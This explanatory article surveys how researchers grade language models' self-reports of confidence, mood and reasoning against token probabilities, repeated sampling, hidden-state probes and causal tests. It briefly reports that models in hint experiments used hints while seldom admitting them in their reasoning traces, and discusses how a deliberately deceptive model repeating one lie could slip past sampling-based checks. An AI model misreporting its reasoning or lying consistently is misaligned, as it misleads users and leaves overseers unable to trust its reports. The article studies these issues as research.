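# Which Internal Quantity Should Count as Ground Truth When Grading a Language Model's Self-Reports

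## What it means to grade a model's report about itself

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write statements about themselves. A model may write that it is 90% sure of an answer, that it feels content, or that it chose option B because of a remark in the question. Researchers call such statements self-reports and increasingly treat them as measurements. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) lists some of the uses: studies ask models for their confidence as a number, welfare assessments by the AI company Anthropic have models rate their own sentiment, and other researchers give models emotion questionnaires.

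A model's self-report is harder to verify than a statement about the world. An atlas can settle a claim about the capital of Peru, but researchers have to check a model's claim about its own confidence against other measurements of the same model, such as the probabilities it assigns to its words, its answers when asked the same question again, patterns in its internal activity, or its later behavior. To grade a self-report, they choose one of these measurements as the standard, called the reference measure (or just the reference), and check whether the report matches it. A self-report is faithful if it agrees with the fact about the model that it describes.

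### From prompt to text

All the reference measures come out of one process, of which Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give a plain account. A model first cuts its prompt into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every layer the model draws on the tokens so far and updates the vector at each position. The vector as it stands at one position after one layer is a hidden state. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as a sum:

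h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + f_l

Here h_l is the hidden state after layer l, a_l is what the layer's attention step brings in from other positions, and f_l is the output of a small network that works on each position separately. Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so information from an early layer can survive to the last one, and an experimenter can look for it at any layer in between.

After the last layer comes the readout. The model multiplies the final hidden state by a large table of numbers, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls the unembedding matrix, and gets one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

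p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

where x_k is the logit of token k and T is the temperature, a setting that the user picks. Suppose only three tokens were in the running, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 the favourite rises to 0.87 and at T = 2 it drops to 0.51, though nothing in the model itself has changed.

The program then draws one token at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. In Keeling and Street's example, the prompt "Who directed Fight Club?" might yield "David" and then "Fincher". The probability of the full answer is the probability of "David" times the probability of "Fincher" given that "David" came first.

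Token probability is measured at the end of the model's computation, just before a token is sampled. Sampling consistency is measured afterward. The researcher asks the same question many times and counts the share of answers that agree in meaning. Keeling and Street point out that the two measures converge in the long run for one-token answers sampled without adjusting the probabilities. They diverge when an answer has several wordings, since "1961" and "August 4, 1961" are different strings of tokens but give the same birth year.

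A probe is a simple classifier or regression that learns to read one property from a model's hidden states, which come before its output. To build one for wellbeing, Martorell and Bianchi had each model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions, once when told to be happy and once when told to be sad. They averaged the hidden states for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, after some rescaling, gives a direction, and a new hidden state's score is how far it extends along that direction.

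The remaining references come from intervening on the model or observing its later behaviour. In a technique called steering, an experimenter adds a direction to the hidden states while the model runs, then asks the model what changed. Because the experimenter created the state, they know the right report in advance. To find the causal effect of some factor on an answer, a researcher changes that factor in the prompt, runs the model again and compares the answers. To find out what the model does later, a researcher only has to offer it a choice and record what it picks.

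Some graders lack the access to use all of these quantities. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of estimating confidence. The first needs hidden states, the second needs token probabilities, and the third needs only the model's text, which may be all that an outsider testing a commercial model has.

### Confidence, states and reasons

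Models report confidence through numbers, labels and tone. In a typical request, from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model sees a multiple-choice question and its own earlier answer, and must choose one of ten confidence labels without explanation. The labels range from "No chance", for a probability of 0.0 to 0.1, to "Almost certain", for 0.9 to 1.0. Confidence stated this way is called verbalised confidence. "It was 1961" and "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure" make the same claim but differ in tone. Researchers score the decisiveness of such passages from 0 to 1, usually with a second language model as the judge.

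Other self-reports describe an internal state or a disposition. Martorell and Bianchi asked their models to rate how happy they were "right now, from 0 to 9", and did the same for interest, focus and impulsivity. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added a direction associated with pain to the hidden states of three models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed and had them choose among pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. A model's prediction of what it would do in a hypothetical situation is also a self-report of this kind, and the obvious reference for grading it is what the model actually does.

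A self-report can also give the reasons for an answer. Many current models write out a reasoning trace, a passage of step-by-step text, before they answer, and readers naturally take the trace as an account of how the model reached its conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that tested this by slipping hints about the answer into the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their traces. The reference here is causal, so if a hint changes the answer, a faithful account of the answer has to include the hint.

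### A report, a reference and a rule

Every grading scheme needs a rule for comparing the report with the reference. For confidence the rule can be plain subtraction. Gani and colleagues score each step of a reasoning trace as

F = 1 − |D − C|

where D is the expressed confidence and C the internal confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1. F is 1 when the two are equal and 0 when they are as far apart as they can be. The formula goes back to Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, who applied it to single claims. Their D is decisiveness, defined as the probability that a reader would give the claim on the strength of the wording alone. For C they drew 20 further answers to the same question and took the share that did not contradict the claim. Nothing in the formula requires that choice. Gani and colleagues put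 three different estimates in the place of C, and describe C frankly as an "estimator-dependent proxy".

If a model never hedges, D is always 1 and F equals C, so a model that is usually confident gets a high average F without ever expressing doubt. For this reason, the 2024 paper also reports an average that gives equal weight to each tenth of the confidence scale, on which a model that never hedges scores 0.5. The five models it covers, from the Gemini and GPT families, did not hedge at all with an ordinary question prompt, so they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. But a model that attached the same moderate hedge to every answer, with D fixed at 0.5, would score about 0.75 on this average even though its hedging did not depend on its confidence.

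Subtraction only works when the report and the reference share a scale. A happiness rating from 0 to 9 and a probe score do not, so Martorell and Bianchi check whether the ratings rise with the probe score. Ferrara compares categories, checking whether the model named the state that the experimenter injected. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report on an internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria, taken from earlier work by Lindsey. Two of them, accuracy and grounding, concern how the report relates to the state. Accuracy requires the report to describe the state correctly. Grounding requires the report to depend on the state, so that changing the state would change the report. A model that always reports calm is accurate when it happens to be calm, but its reports are not grounded.

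A report can also match its reference because the reference is easy to predict from the prompt. Suppose a model claims high confidence about famous people and low confidence about obscure ones. Anyone who reads the questions could predict that pattern, so the match does not prove that the model drew on anything inside itself. The standard check is an input-only baseline, a predictor that sees only the prompt. If it predicts the reference as well as the model's reports do, those reports give no evidence of privileged access, which means information about itself that a model has and an outside observer with the same input lacks.

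Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ran this check on an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues that had seemed to demonstrate introspection. In the original experiment, a model read short first-person sentences about decent and indecent acts, each with a label computed from the model's own hidden states, and then did well at predicting the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the token vectors from before the first layer, where the model has not yet computed anything, and these matched or beat the model on one version of the task. For another version, they shuffled the labels used to construct the hidden-state measurement, so that it no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell nearly to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

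Ferrara included a version of the same control in the pain experiment. In a text-only condition, the model received its own altered answer with no direction added to its hidden states. In 106 of 108 comparisons on the smaller models, injecting the state raised the rate of correct reports by less than 2.5 percentage points over the text-only condition.

Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, but *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the results on privileged access as mixed. A report that fails to beat the baseline may still be faithful. Someone who only wants to know how sure a model is can use a number that the model inferred from surface features of the question, provided the number is right. The baseline matters when someone claims that the model got the number by introspection.

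### Faithful and wrong

Faithfulness measures how well a report matches the model itself rather than the world. It is easy to confuse with calibration, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct. When a calibrated model states 80% confidence, four in five of its answers are right.

A model can report its confidence correctly and still be badly calibrated, as a thought experiment in the 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues shows. A model learns a falsehood from conspiracy channels, repeats it every time anyone asks, and gives it a high probability. If the model says it is 95% sure, it describes itself correctly, but it is badly calibrated if most of what it learned there is false. To become calibrated, it would have to say something like "I think so, but I'm really not sure", which would be a false report about its own confidence. Yona, Geva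 and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and hold that only more knowledge can remove them.

In the opposite case, a model attaches 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right, so its calibration is perfect. But if its internal confidence is 0.95 on half the questions and 0.25 on the other half, F is 0.65 on every answer. Keeling and Street repeat a related warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

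Two statistics for confidence scores recur in this literature. Expected calibration error groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 1.0 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random guessing. The model that always gives 60% confidence has an expected calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Unlike F, both statistics need an answer key.

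That difference is a large part of the case for grading against the model. Yona and colleagues (2026) report that AUROC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, which leaves models far from able to pick out their own errors. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Faithfulness is a less demanding standard because everything the report has to match is inside the model. A model that cannot tell whether it is right could still correctly report how uncertain it is. This argument holds only if there is a definite internal quantity to match.

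### One birth year, four numbers

In an invented example, a model gives 1947 as the birth year of a minor composer and reports 90% confidence. A researcher with full access to the model takes three measurements. The token probability of the year is 0.62. Seven of ten fresh samples give the same year. A probe trained to estimate confidence from the hidden states returns 0.35.

The researcher then asks the question again, but now a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and passing earns 0. The model passes. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, which is positive only when p is above 2/3. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the general rule that when a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering has a higher expected score than passing only when confidence is above t.

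| Measure | Value | F for the "90% sure" report | Expected score from answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.90 | – | +0.70 | answer |
| Sampling consistency | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 | answer |
| Token probability | 0.62 | 0.72 | −0.14 | pass |
| Probe | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.95 | pass |

The model's behaviour fits the token probability and the probe, but not the samples, and it fits the report least of all. The same sentence scores 0.80 or 0.45 depending on which reference is used to grade it, and the composer's real year of birth does not affect the score.

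Some of these conflicts are weaker than they look. With only ten samples, a model whose answers agree 62% of the time in the long run would still produce seven or more matching answers about 43% of the time. So the samples and the token probability may not disagree, even though they fall on opposite sides of 2/3. The pass is also ambiguous, because it indicates confidence below 2/3 only if the model takes the stakes into account. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) mentions an earlier training method that put the required confidence in the prompt and failed to produce distinct behaviour at different levels. A model like that might pass whatever the penalty. The researcher could check by lowering the penalty to 1 point, which moves the threshold to 1/2. A model that acts on 0.62 should then answer, while one that acts on 0.35 should still pass.

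Better measurement of this kind would narrow the gaps, but it would not show which row of the table the report was about. Gani and colleagues found that their three estimates disagree substantially on identical reasoning traces, so the problem extends beyond invented composers. Keeling and Street consider the evidence that models have degrees of belief at all inconclusive, and think existing techniques might miss them even if they exist. It remains open which of these numbers, if any, "90% sure" ought to match.

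## The case for token probabilities and for agreement among repeated samples

Two of the composer's four numbers, the token probability of 0.62 and the seven matching samples out of ten, both describe the same probability distribution over answers, which the model computes from the question. A researcher with access to the logits can read this distribution directly, and one without access can estimate it by asking the question repeatedly. Both researchers assume that a model's confidence in an answer is its probability of giving that answer, but they differ on what counts as the same answer.

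### Probabilities of strings

For an answer of several tokens the basic quantity is the sequence likelihood, which is the product of each token's probability given the question and the tokens before it. Researchers usually work with its logarithm. For an answer s with tokens s_1 to s_N and a question x,

log p(s | x) = Σ_i log p(s_i | s_1, …, s_(i−1), x)

Each extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number no greater than 1, which gives long answers low scores regardless of their content. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a likelihood of 0.73 and a twenty-token answer has a likelihood of 0.12. The common correction is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, N. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, p(s | x)^(1/N), which is 0.9 for both answers.

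Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, observe that the length correction has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification. It assumes that uncertainty does not grow with length, but sometimes it does. When a trivia question calls for one or two words, a rambling answer may well be less certain. In their tests, the correction had a large effect on a conversational dataset with answers of mixed length and no effect on a trivia dataset.

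A third quantity, P(True), avoids the problem of wording. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model propose an answer, asked it in a new prompt whether that answer was true or false, and measured the probability it assigned to "True". The verdict is a single token, however long the answer is. With a few worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were well calibrated, and they separated right from wrong answers better when the prompt also listed several of the model's other attempts.

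P(True) is an awkward standard for grading self-reports because it is nearly a self-report itself. The experimenter asks the model a question and reads the answer from the logits instead of the text. Kadavath and colleagues class it as a question about the world, since the truth of the answer is an external fact. They add that their models could not distinguish tokens they had written from tokens someone else had supplied, so P(True) would treat a stranger's answer the same way. For a question about the model itself, they trained an extra output, P(IK), to predict, before the model proposed an answer, whether it would answer correctly. Even P(IK) might only have learned which questions are hard in general, but when they compared two models of similar ability with different training data, each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

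The case for using sequence likelihood as the reference is simpler. It is by definition the probability that the model will produce a given string, so nobody has to argue that it influences what the model says. Computing it exactly for a given prompt takes a single pass through the network, with no extra training, sampling or second model as judge.

### Asking and measuring

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, made this argument about knowledge of language. To find out whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Or the researcher can quote the fragment in a question and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If the model could report its own predictions perfectly,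 the two methods would give the same probabilities.

In practice they did not. Hu and Levy tested six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two words, judging a sentence on its own, and choosing the better of two sentences. Direct measurement gave the best results in nearly every case. Agreement between the two methods weakened as the task moved away from next-word prediction and as more of the question's text separated the fragment from the reply.

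They compare the gap to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker manages to do on a given occasion. On this view, string probabilities reflect the model's competence, and prompted answers are a performance that may fall short of it. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom they cite, rejects the distinction for language models. He argues that a person can correct a slip given more time, but a model computes the same distribution however much time it has, so it has no competence separate from its behaviour.

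In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) used the comparison to test for privileged access. They gave 21 open models (1.5 to 405 billion parameters) pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. For each pair, they computed a direct preference from the difference between the two sentences' log probabilities, and a prompted preference from eight questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model can consult its own probabilities, its prompted preferences should follow them more closely than they follow another model's.

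A model could pass that test just because no other model resembles it. Song and colleagues therefore included near-copies, such as models trained by the same recipe from different random starting points, and controlled statistically for how similar any two models' direct preferences were. On the 294 pairs where the models disagreed, the correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's prompted answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-copy. A second experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result, even on nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where there was no correct answer that could make the two measures agree.

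This is good evidence that the prompted answers were not readings of the models' own string probabilities. It is weaker evidence that they were unfaithful, because the models were asked whether a sentence was grammatical, not how probable they found it. Among models with 70 billion parameters or more, the prompted answers were also more accurate than the probability comparisons, which suggests that the probabilities do not fully measure what those models know about grammar. Song and colleagues conclude that prompted knowledge is real but distinct from the knowledge a model uses to assign probabilities.

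A request for a confidence rating is more plainly about the answer the model has just given. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether log-probability predicts such ratings, and registered the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting data. Seven small models answered 524 trivia questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Cacioli measured prediction by R², the share of the variation in stated confidence that length-normalised log-probability accounts for on held-out questions, and set 0.20 as the threshold for a useful prediction. The median R² was 0.06. The mean was −0.60, worse than guessing the average rating every time, but this was mostly due to one model whose ratings barely varied.

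That lack of variation limits the result. On average the models gave a confidence of 95 or more on 91.7% of questions, and two of them never gave a rating below 50. No measurement of a model can predict differences between ratings that hardly differ. A version with ten verbal labels gave a mean R² of 0.03, but its prompt disrupted the models so much that five of the seven answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. The experiment shows that small models asked in this bare way give ratings that do not track their token probabilities. It does not show whether the ratings would track them in a model that used a wider range.

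### From strings to meanings

Supporters of sampling consistency think that sequence likelihood measures the wrong unit. A model that wavers between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is uncertain about wording and about nothing else. Kuhn and colleagues proposed a measure called semantic entropy to remove that kind of uncertainty. It takes three steps:

1. Sample a number of answers to the same question.
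2. Sort them into clusters by meaning. A small language model trained to detect implication compares pairs of answers in the context of the question, and two answers share a cluster only if each implies the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster c and compute the entropy over clusters:

SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x)

Entropy is zero when all the probability falls on one meaning and rises as the probability spreads across several. In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers, and 0.33 if the first two are clustered because they mean the same thing.

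The number of distinct meanings alone was informative. Across ten sampled answers per trivia question, their largest model produced an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when it was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) then compared methods across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for P(True). A variant that uses no token probabilities and only counts the samples in each meaning cluster did about as well.

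All of these scores measure how well a method picks out wrong answers, so they bear only indirectly on faithfulness. They do show that variation in wording is noise when the aim is to catch errors, and it is very likely noise in a measure of confidence too. A more practical problem is that semantic entropy measures uncertainty across all the sampled answers to a question, while a self-report is usually about one answer. In the Paris example, the entropy is 0.33 whether the model replies "Paris" or "London", but a claim to be 90% sure would fit only "Paris".

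In 2024, Yona and colleagues defined confidence in a claim as the share of further answers that do not contradict it, a measure that applies to each answer separately. They chose contradiction over two-way implication because models tend to add more detail than necessary. Suppose a model is asked where Barack Obama was born and sometimes answers "Hawaii" and sometimes "Honolulu, Hawaii". The first does not imply the second, so the clustering method would count two meanings and indicate uncertainty, even though the answers are compatible.

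Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that this definition gives expressions of confidence a meaning people can use. Expressing confidence means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and expressing uncertainty means it might well contradict itself. Anyone with access to a chatbot can check this without logits or an answer key.

### Five strings, two cities

In another invented case, a model has five possible replies when asked where the composer was born. Each reply's token count includes the marker that ends it.

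| Reply | Tokens | Sequence likelihood | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graz | 2 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Graz, Austria | 4 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| In Graz | 3 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| She was born in Graz. | 7 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Vienna | 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Suppose the model replies "Graz" and reports 90% confidence. The report is badly overconfident relative to the sequence likelihood of 0.30, and its faithfulness score F is 0.40. Length normalisation raises F to 0.65, but the correction is arbitrary here, because the same claim would have scored 0.88 if the model had written the full sentence. About 18 of 20 fresh samples would name Graz in one form or another. None of these contradict the claim, so the reference is 0.90 and the report matches it exactly. A strict clustering judge might put "Graz, Austria" in its own cluster, leaving 0.68 for "Graz" and an F of 0.78.

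The meaning-level reading is right here, because "90% sure" is about which city is the answer, not how it is worded. But the 0.90 is itself a sum of token probabilities, so someone who prefers token probabilities could accept it and say the mistake was counting only one wording. In practice, nobody can list every way of phrasing an answer, and Kuhn and colleagues call it intractable to compute the total probability of a meaning in free text. Sampling is a way to estimate that sum.

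When the possible answers are fixed in advance, reading token probabilities directly is better than sampling. Kadavath and colleagues found their largest models well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where every answer is a single token. They would not expect this if the model had to divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Token probabilities are also far more precise when the model is nearly certain. If a model would repeat its answer 97% of the time, 20 samples will all give that answer in 54% of trials, so a researcher who relies on samples often cannot distinguish 0.97 from 1.

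### Grading hedges by agreement

Most research on whether models hedge faithfully uses sampling consistency as its reference. Yona and colleagues average F, giving every level of confidence equal weight, and call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). The equal weighting makes models comparable, because a model that never hedges scores 0.5 however confident it usually is.

The best score in the 2024 study was 0.70, which Gemini Ultra achieved on questions about obscure people and works when instructed to hedge if uncertain. Its score fell to 0.53 when the researchers added worked examples to that instruction. The 2026 paper reports scores between 0.5 and 0.7 for current models and concludes that their hedging is only weakly related to their confidence.

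The conclusion may be too generous. The paper treats 0.5 as the score of a model whose hedging is independent of its confidence, but a model that expresses every claim with the same decisiveness d scores

1 − (d² + (1 − d)²)/2

The 2024 scoring prompt assigns a decisiveness of 0.8 to a sentence that begins with "I think". The formula then gives 0.66, so a model that began every answer with "I think" would score near the top of the reported range without any sensitivity to its own uncertainty. To detect that sensitivity, a researcher has to check whether decisiveness rises with confidence. Yona and colleagues checked this in 2024 for two of their best-scoring combinations and found a weak correlation.

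*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the measurements to 16 models and 10 datasets. Generic requests to express uncertainty helped only slightly, and methods that train or prompt a model to match its confidence to its accuracy could make its hedges less faithful. Prompting models to reflect on their own confidence before answering improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

They also re-examined how a judge model scores decisiveness. They added hedges to 300 answers and compared the judge's scores with survey data on how people read the same phrases. Scores from the 2024 setup correlated with the human ratings at 0.21, and scores from their own setup at 0.67. Some of the poor scores in earlier work may therefore reflect inaccurate scoring of the hedges rather than a fault in the model or the reference.

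Liu and colleagues say in a footnote that they tried other measures of confidence but left them out of the main experiments because these aligned poorly with decisiveness. That is a questionable way to choose a reference for testing whether a model's hedges match its confidence, because picking the measure that best matches the hedges makes models look more faithful than a neutral choice would. They do report a comparison of the measures separately.

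All this work assumes that a hedge means what a human reader takes it to mean. A model might instead use "perhaps" whenever its samples nearly all agree, and a reader who knew this habit could still interpret it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested that possibility on 13 models and 11 datasets. For each model and dataset, they computed the average sampling consistency of sentences containing a given hedge, then used that average to predict the consistency of new sentences with the same hedge.

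The predictions worked fairly well on new questions from the same dataset, with average errors between 0.08 and 0.16. On other datasets the errors grew to between 0.12 and 0.29, and GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. For most models, the order of the hedges from most to least confident looked stable across datasets, but much of that stability came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

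The hedges also differed little within a dataset. The spread was smallest in Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the standard deviation was about 8% of the mean. Liu and Cohan attribute the narrow spread to poor use of hedges, and point out that sampling consistency generally ranged from 0 to 1 within a task. But a range does not show where most answers fall. If a strong model's samples agree on nearly every question, every hedge will have high average consistency, and the small spread will partly reflect that agreement.

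### Cost and choice of settings

Sampling ten answers to one question takes ten times as much computation as generating one, the judge may need up to 45 pairwise comparisons, and a long reasoning trace for every answer adds still more. Kuhn and colleagues reply that fewer than 20 samples are often enough and that their judge is so small that a comparison takes less time than generating one token from the main model. Liu and Cohan describe sampling as an offline diagnostic, so the evaluator does it once and the model needs no extra computation when it tells a user "I think". *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same logic to training. It describes using confidence estimates from samples to build a set of faithfully hedged answers, on which a model learns to hedge in a single response.

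Token probabilities take little compute to obtain, but they are not always available. OpenAI removed the option to get arbitrary token probabilities from one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Farquhar and colleagues developed the count-based version of semantic entropy because GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities at the time.

Both references also depend on the temperature, since a lower setting favours the most likely answer and makes the samples agree more often. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5, but they were looking for the temperature that best separates right from wrong answers, which may not be the one that best describes the model. A temperature of 1 is easier to defend for grading self-reports because it leaves the model's probabilities unadjusted. Liu and colleagues generated their comparison answers with beam search,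 which keeps the highest-scoring continuations instead of drawing at random, so the share that agree does not directly estimate how often the model would give the same answer again.

Measured agreement also depends on how the judge compares samples. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in another, and the clustering step counted these as different meanings and flagged the answer as unreliable. Evasions are harder to classify. Under the 2024 instructions from Yona and colleagues, a sample that avoids the question does not contradict the claim, so if ten of 20 samples repeat the claim and ten decline to answer, the confidence is 1. Liu and colleagues ask whether each sample supports the claim and count an inapplicable verdict as half. The same samples would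 then score 0.75 if the judge marks the evasions as inapplicable, or 0.5 if it treats them as lack of support.

Defenders cite checks against human labels. The 2024 judge's confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores from the researchers' own labels for 100 examples, and the clustering judge of Kuhn and colleagues agreed with human labels in 92.7% of trivia cases. These checks show that a judge applies its rule correctly, but they do not settle whether the rule should count a refusal as doubt.

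### When every sample is wrong

The most common objection is that a model can be consistently wrong. If it has learned a popular misconception, its samples agree and its token probabilities are high, so neither measure reveals the error. Farquhar and colleagues restrict their method to what they call confabulations, errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for instance, a model sometimes named the correct protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one.

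This is a serious gap when the goal is to detect errors, but it is the intended result when grading self-reports. Yona and colleagues answer the objection by classing such errors as honest mistakes.

That reply assumes that consistency reflects how well supported an answer is inside the model, but training can produce consistency in other ways. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the usual methods for turning a raw model into an assistant push it towards its most likely answers and make it more overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same in models trained on human feedback, which looked badly calibrated until adjusting the temperature corrected most of the problem. Suppose such training turns a 60–40 split between two answers into 95–5. A report of 60% confidence would then get an F of 0.65 against either output measure, even if the network still held the evidence that produced the original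 split.

Deliberate deception is a more extreme version of the problem. Kuhn and colleagues warn that semantic entropy cannot detect it, because a model that tells the same lie every time has an entropy of zero. Its output distribution would look the same as that of a model that firmly and honestly believed its answer, so any difference would have to be in the hidden states.

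## The case for probes on hidden states

The lowest of the composer's four numbers, 0.35, came from a probe. Supporters of probes hope that hidden states contain information that the text leaves out, such as the difference between a firm belief and a consistent lie. Whether a probe detects that information depends largely on how the researcher built the probe.

### Building a probe

The researcher starts by running the model on hundreds or thousands of prompts and saving the hidden states at one layer and position, often the last token of the question or of the answer. Each hidden state then gets a label, such as 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Next, a fitting program looks for weights w and a constant b that turn a hidden state h into a probability:

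p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w · h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the products. The program chooses w and b to minimise a loss, which is −log p for an example labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) for an example labelled 0. A hidden state can contain several thousand numbers, so with few examples some set of weights will fit almost any labels. The last step is therefore to test the probe on examples not used to fit it.

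Because the loss is largest for confident mistakes, p tends towards the share of similar examples labelled 1. A probe fitted this way is usually roughly calibrated to its label on data like its training data.

If the label is a number, such as the share of 50 attempts that were correct, researchers fit a regression instead of a classifier. For long reasoning traces, they often combine the hidden states of many tokens before fitting the probe. An attention probe combines them with a weighted average and learns how much weight to give each token.

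### What the label measures

Probes are trained the same way whatever the labels are, so the labels determine what the score means. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes fitting the same type of classifier twice with the same settings, once to predict whether the model's answer is correct and once to predict whether the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers is above or below the median. The second classifier therefore estimates how consistent the model's answers are in meaning.

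A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer has high self-agreement but is still incorrect. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for detecting wrong answers with semantic entropy, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes trained on correctness. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reports that self-agreement is generally easier to predict from hidden states than correctness is, and that probes trained on self-agreement are better at finding errors on unfamiliar tasks. One plausible reason is that self-agreement depends only on the model, while correctness also depends on the world.

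A high score on Martorell and Bianchi's mood probes means that the hidden states resemble those of a model told to act happy.

The probe's 0.35 for the composer question is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what labels it was trained on. If the labels recorded correctness, the model was right on about 35% of questions with similar hidden states. That is compatible with seven matching samples out of ten, since a model can be more consistent than it is accurate. If the labels recorded self-agreement, the probe estimated 0.35 for a quantity the researcher measured directly as 0.70, and the gap is most likely an error in the probe. A probe trained to predict another reference can save computation, but its output is a weak reason to overrule that reference when the two disagree.

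Correctness labels have a different drawback because they bring in the experimenter's knowledge. The model that learned a falsehood from conspiracy channels, for example, truthfully reports 95% confidence in it. A probe trained with an answer key may learn that this model is usually wrong about such topics and return a low score. Grading against that score would make the model's accurate self-report look unfaithful, because the researcher would be measuring calibration instead of faithfulness.

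### Information the model does not state

The main argument for probes is that models have information about their own reliability that they don't report. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested this on three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In separate prompts, they asked each model to solve a problem, to rate its confidence without solving the problem, and to both solve the problem and rate its confidence.

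With the first prompt, which did not mention confidence, they fitted a probe to predict how often the model would answer each question correctly across 50 attempts. They took the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's scores still correlated with accuracy at r = 0.80.

They fitted another probe to predict the model's stated confidence and compared the two probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They take this to mean that the model represents how likely it is to be right separately from the confidence it will state, and that it is overconfident because it doesn't use the first when it reports the second.

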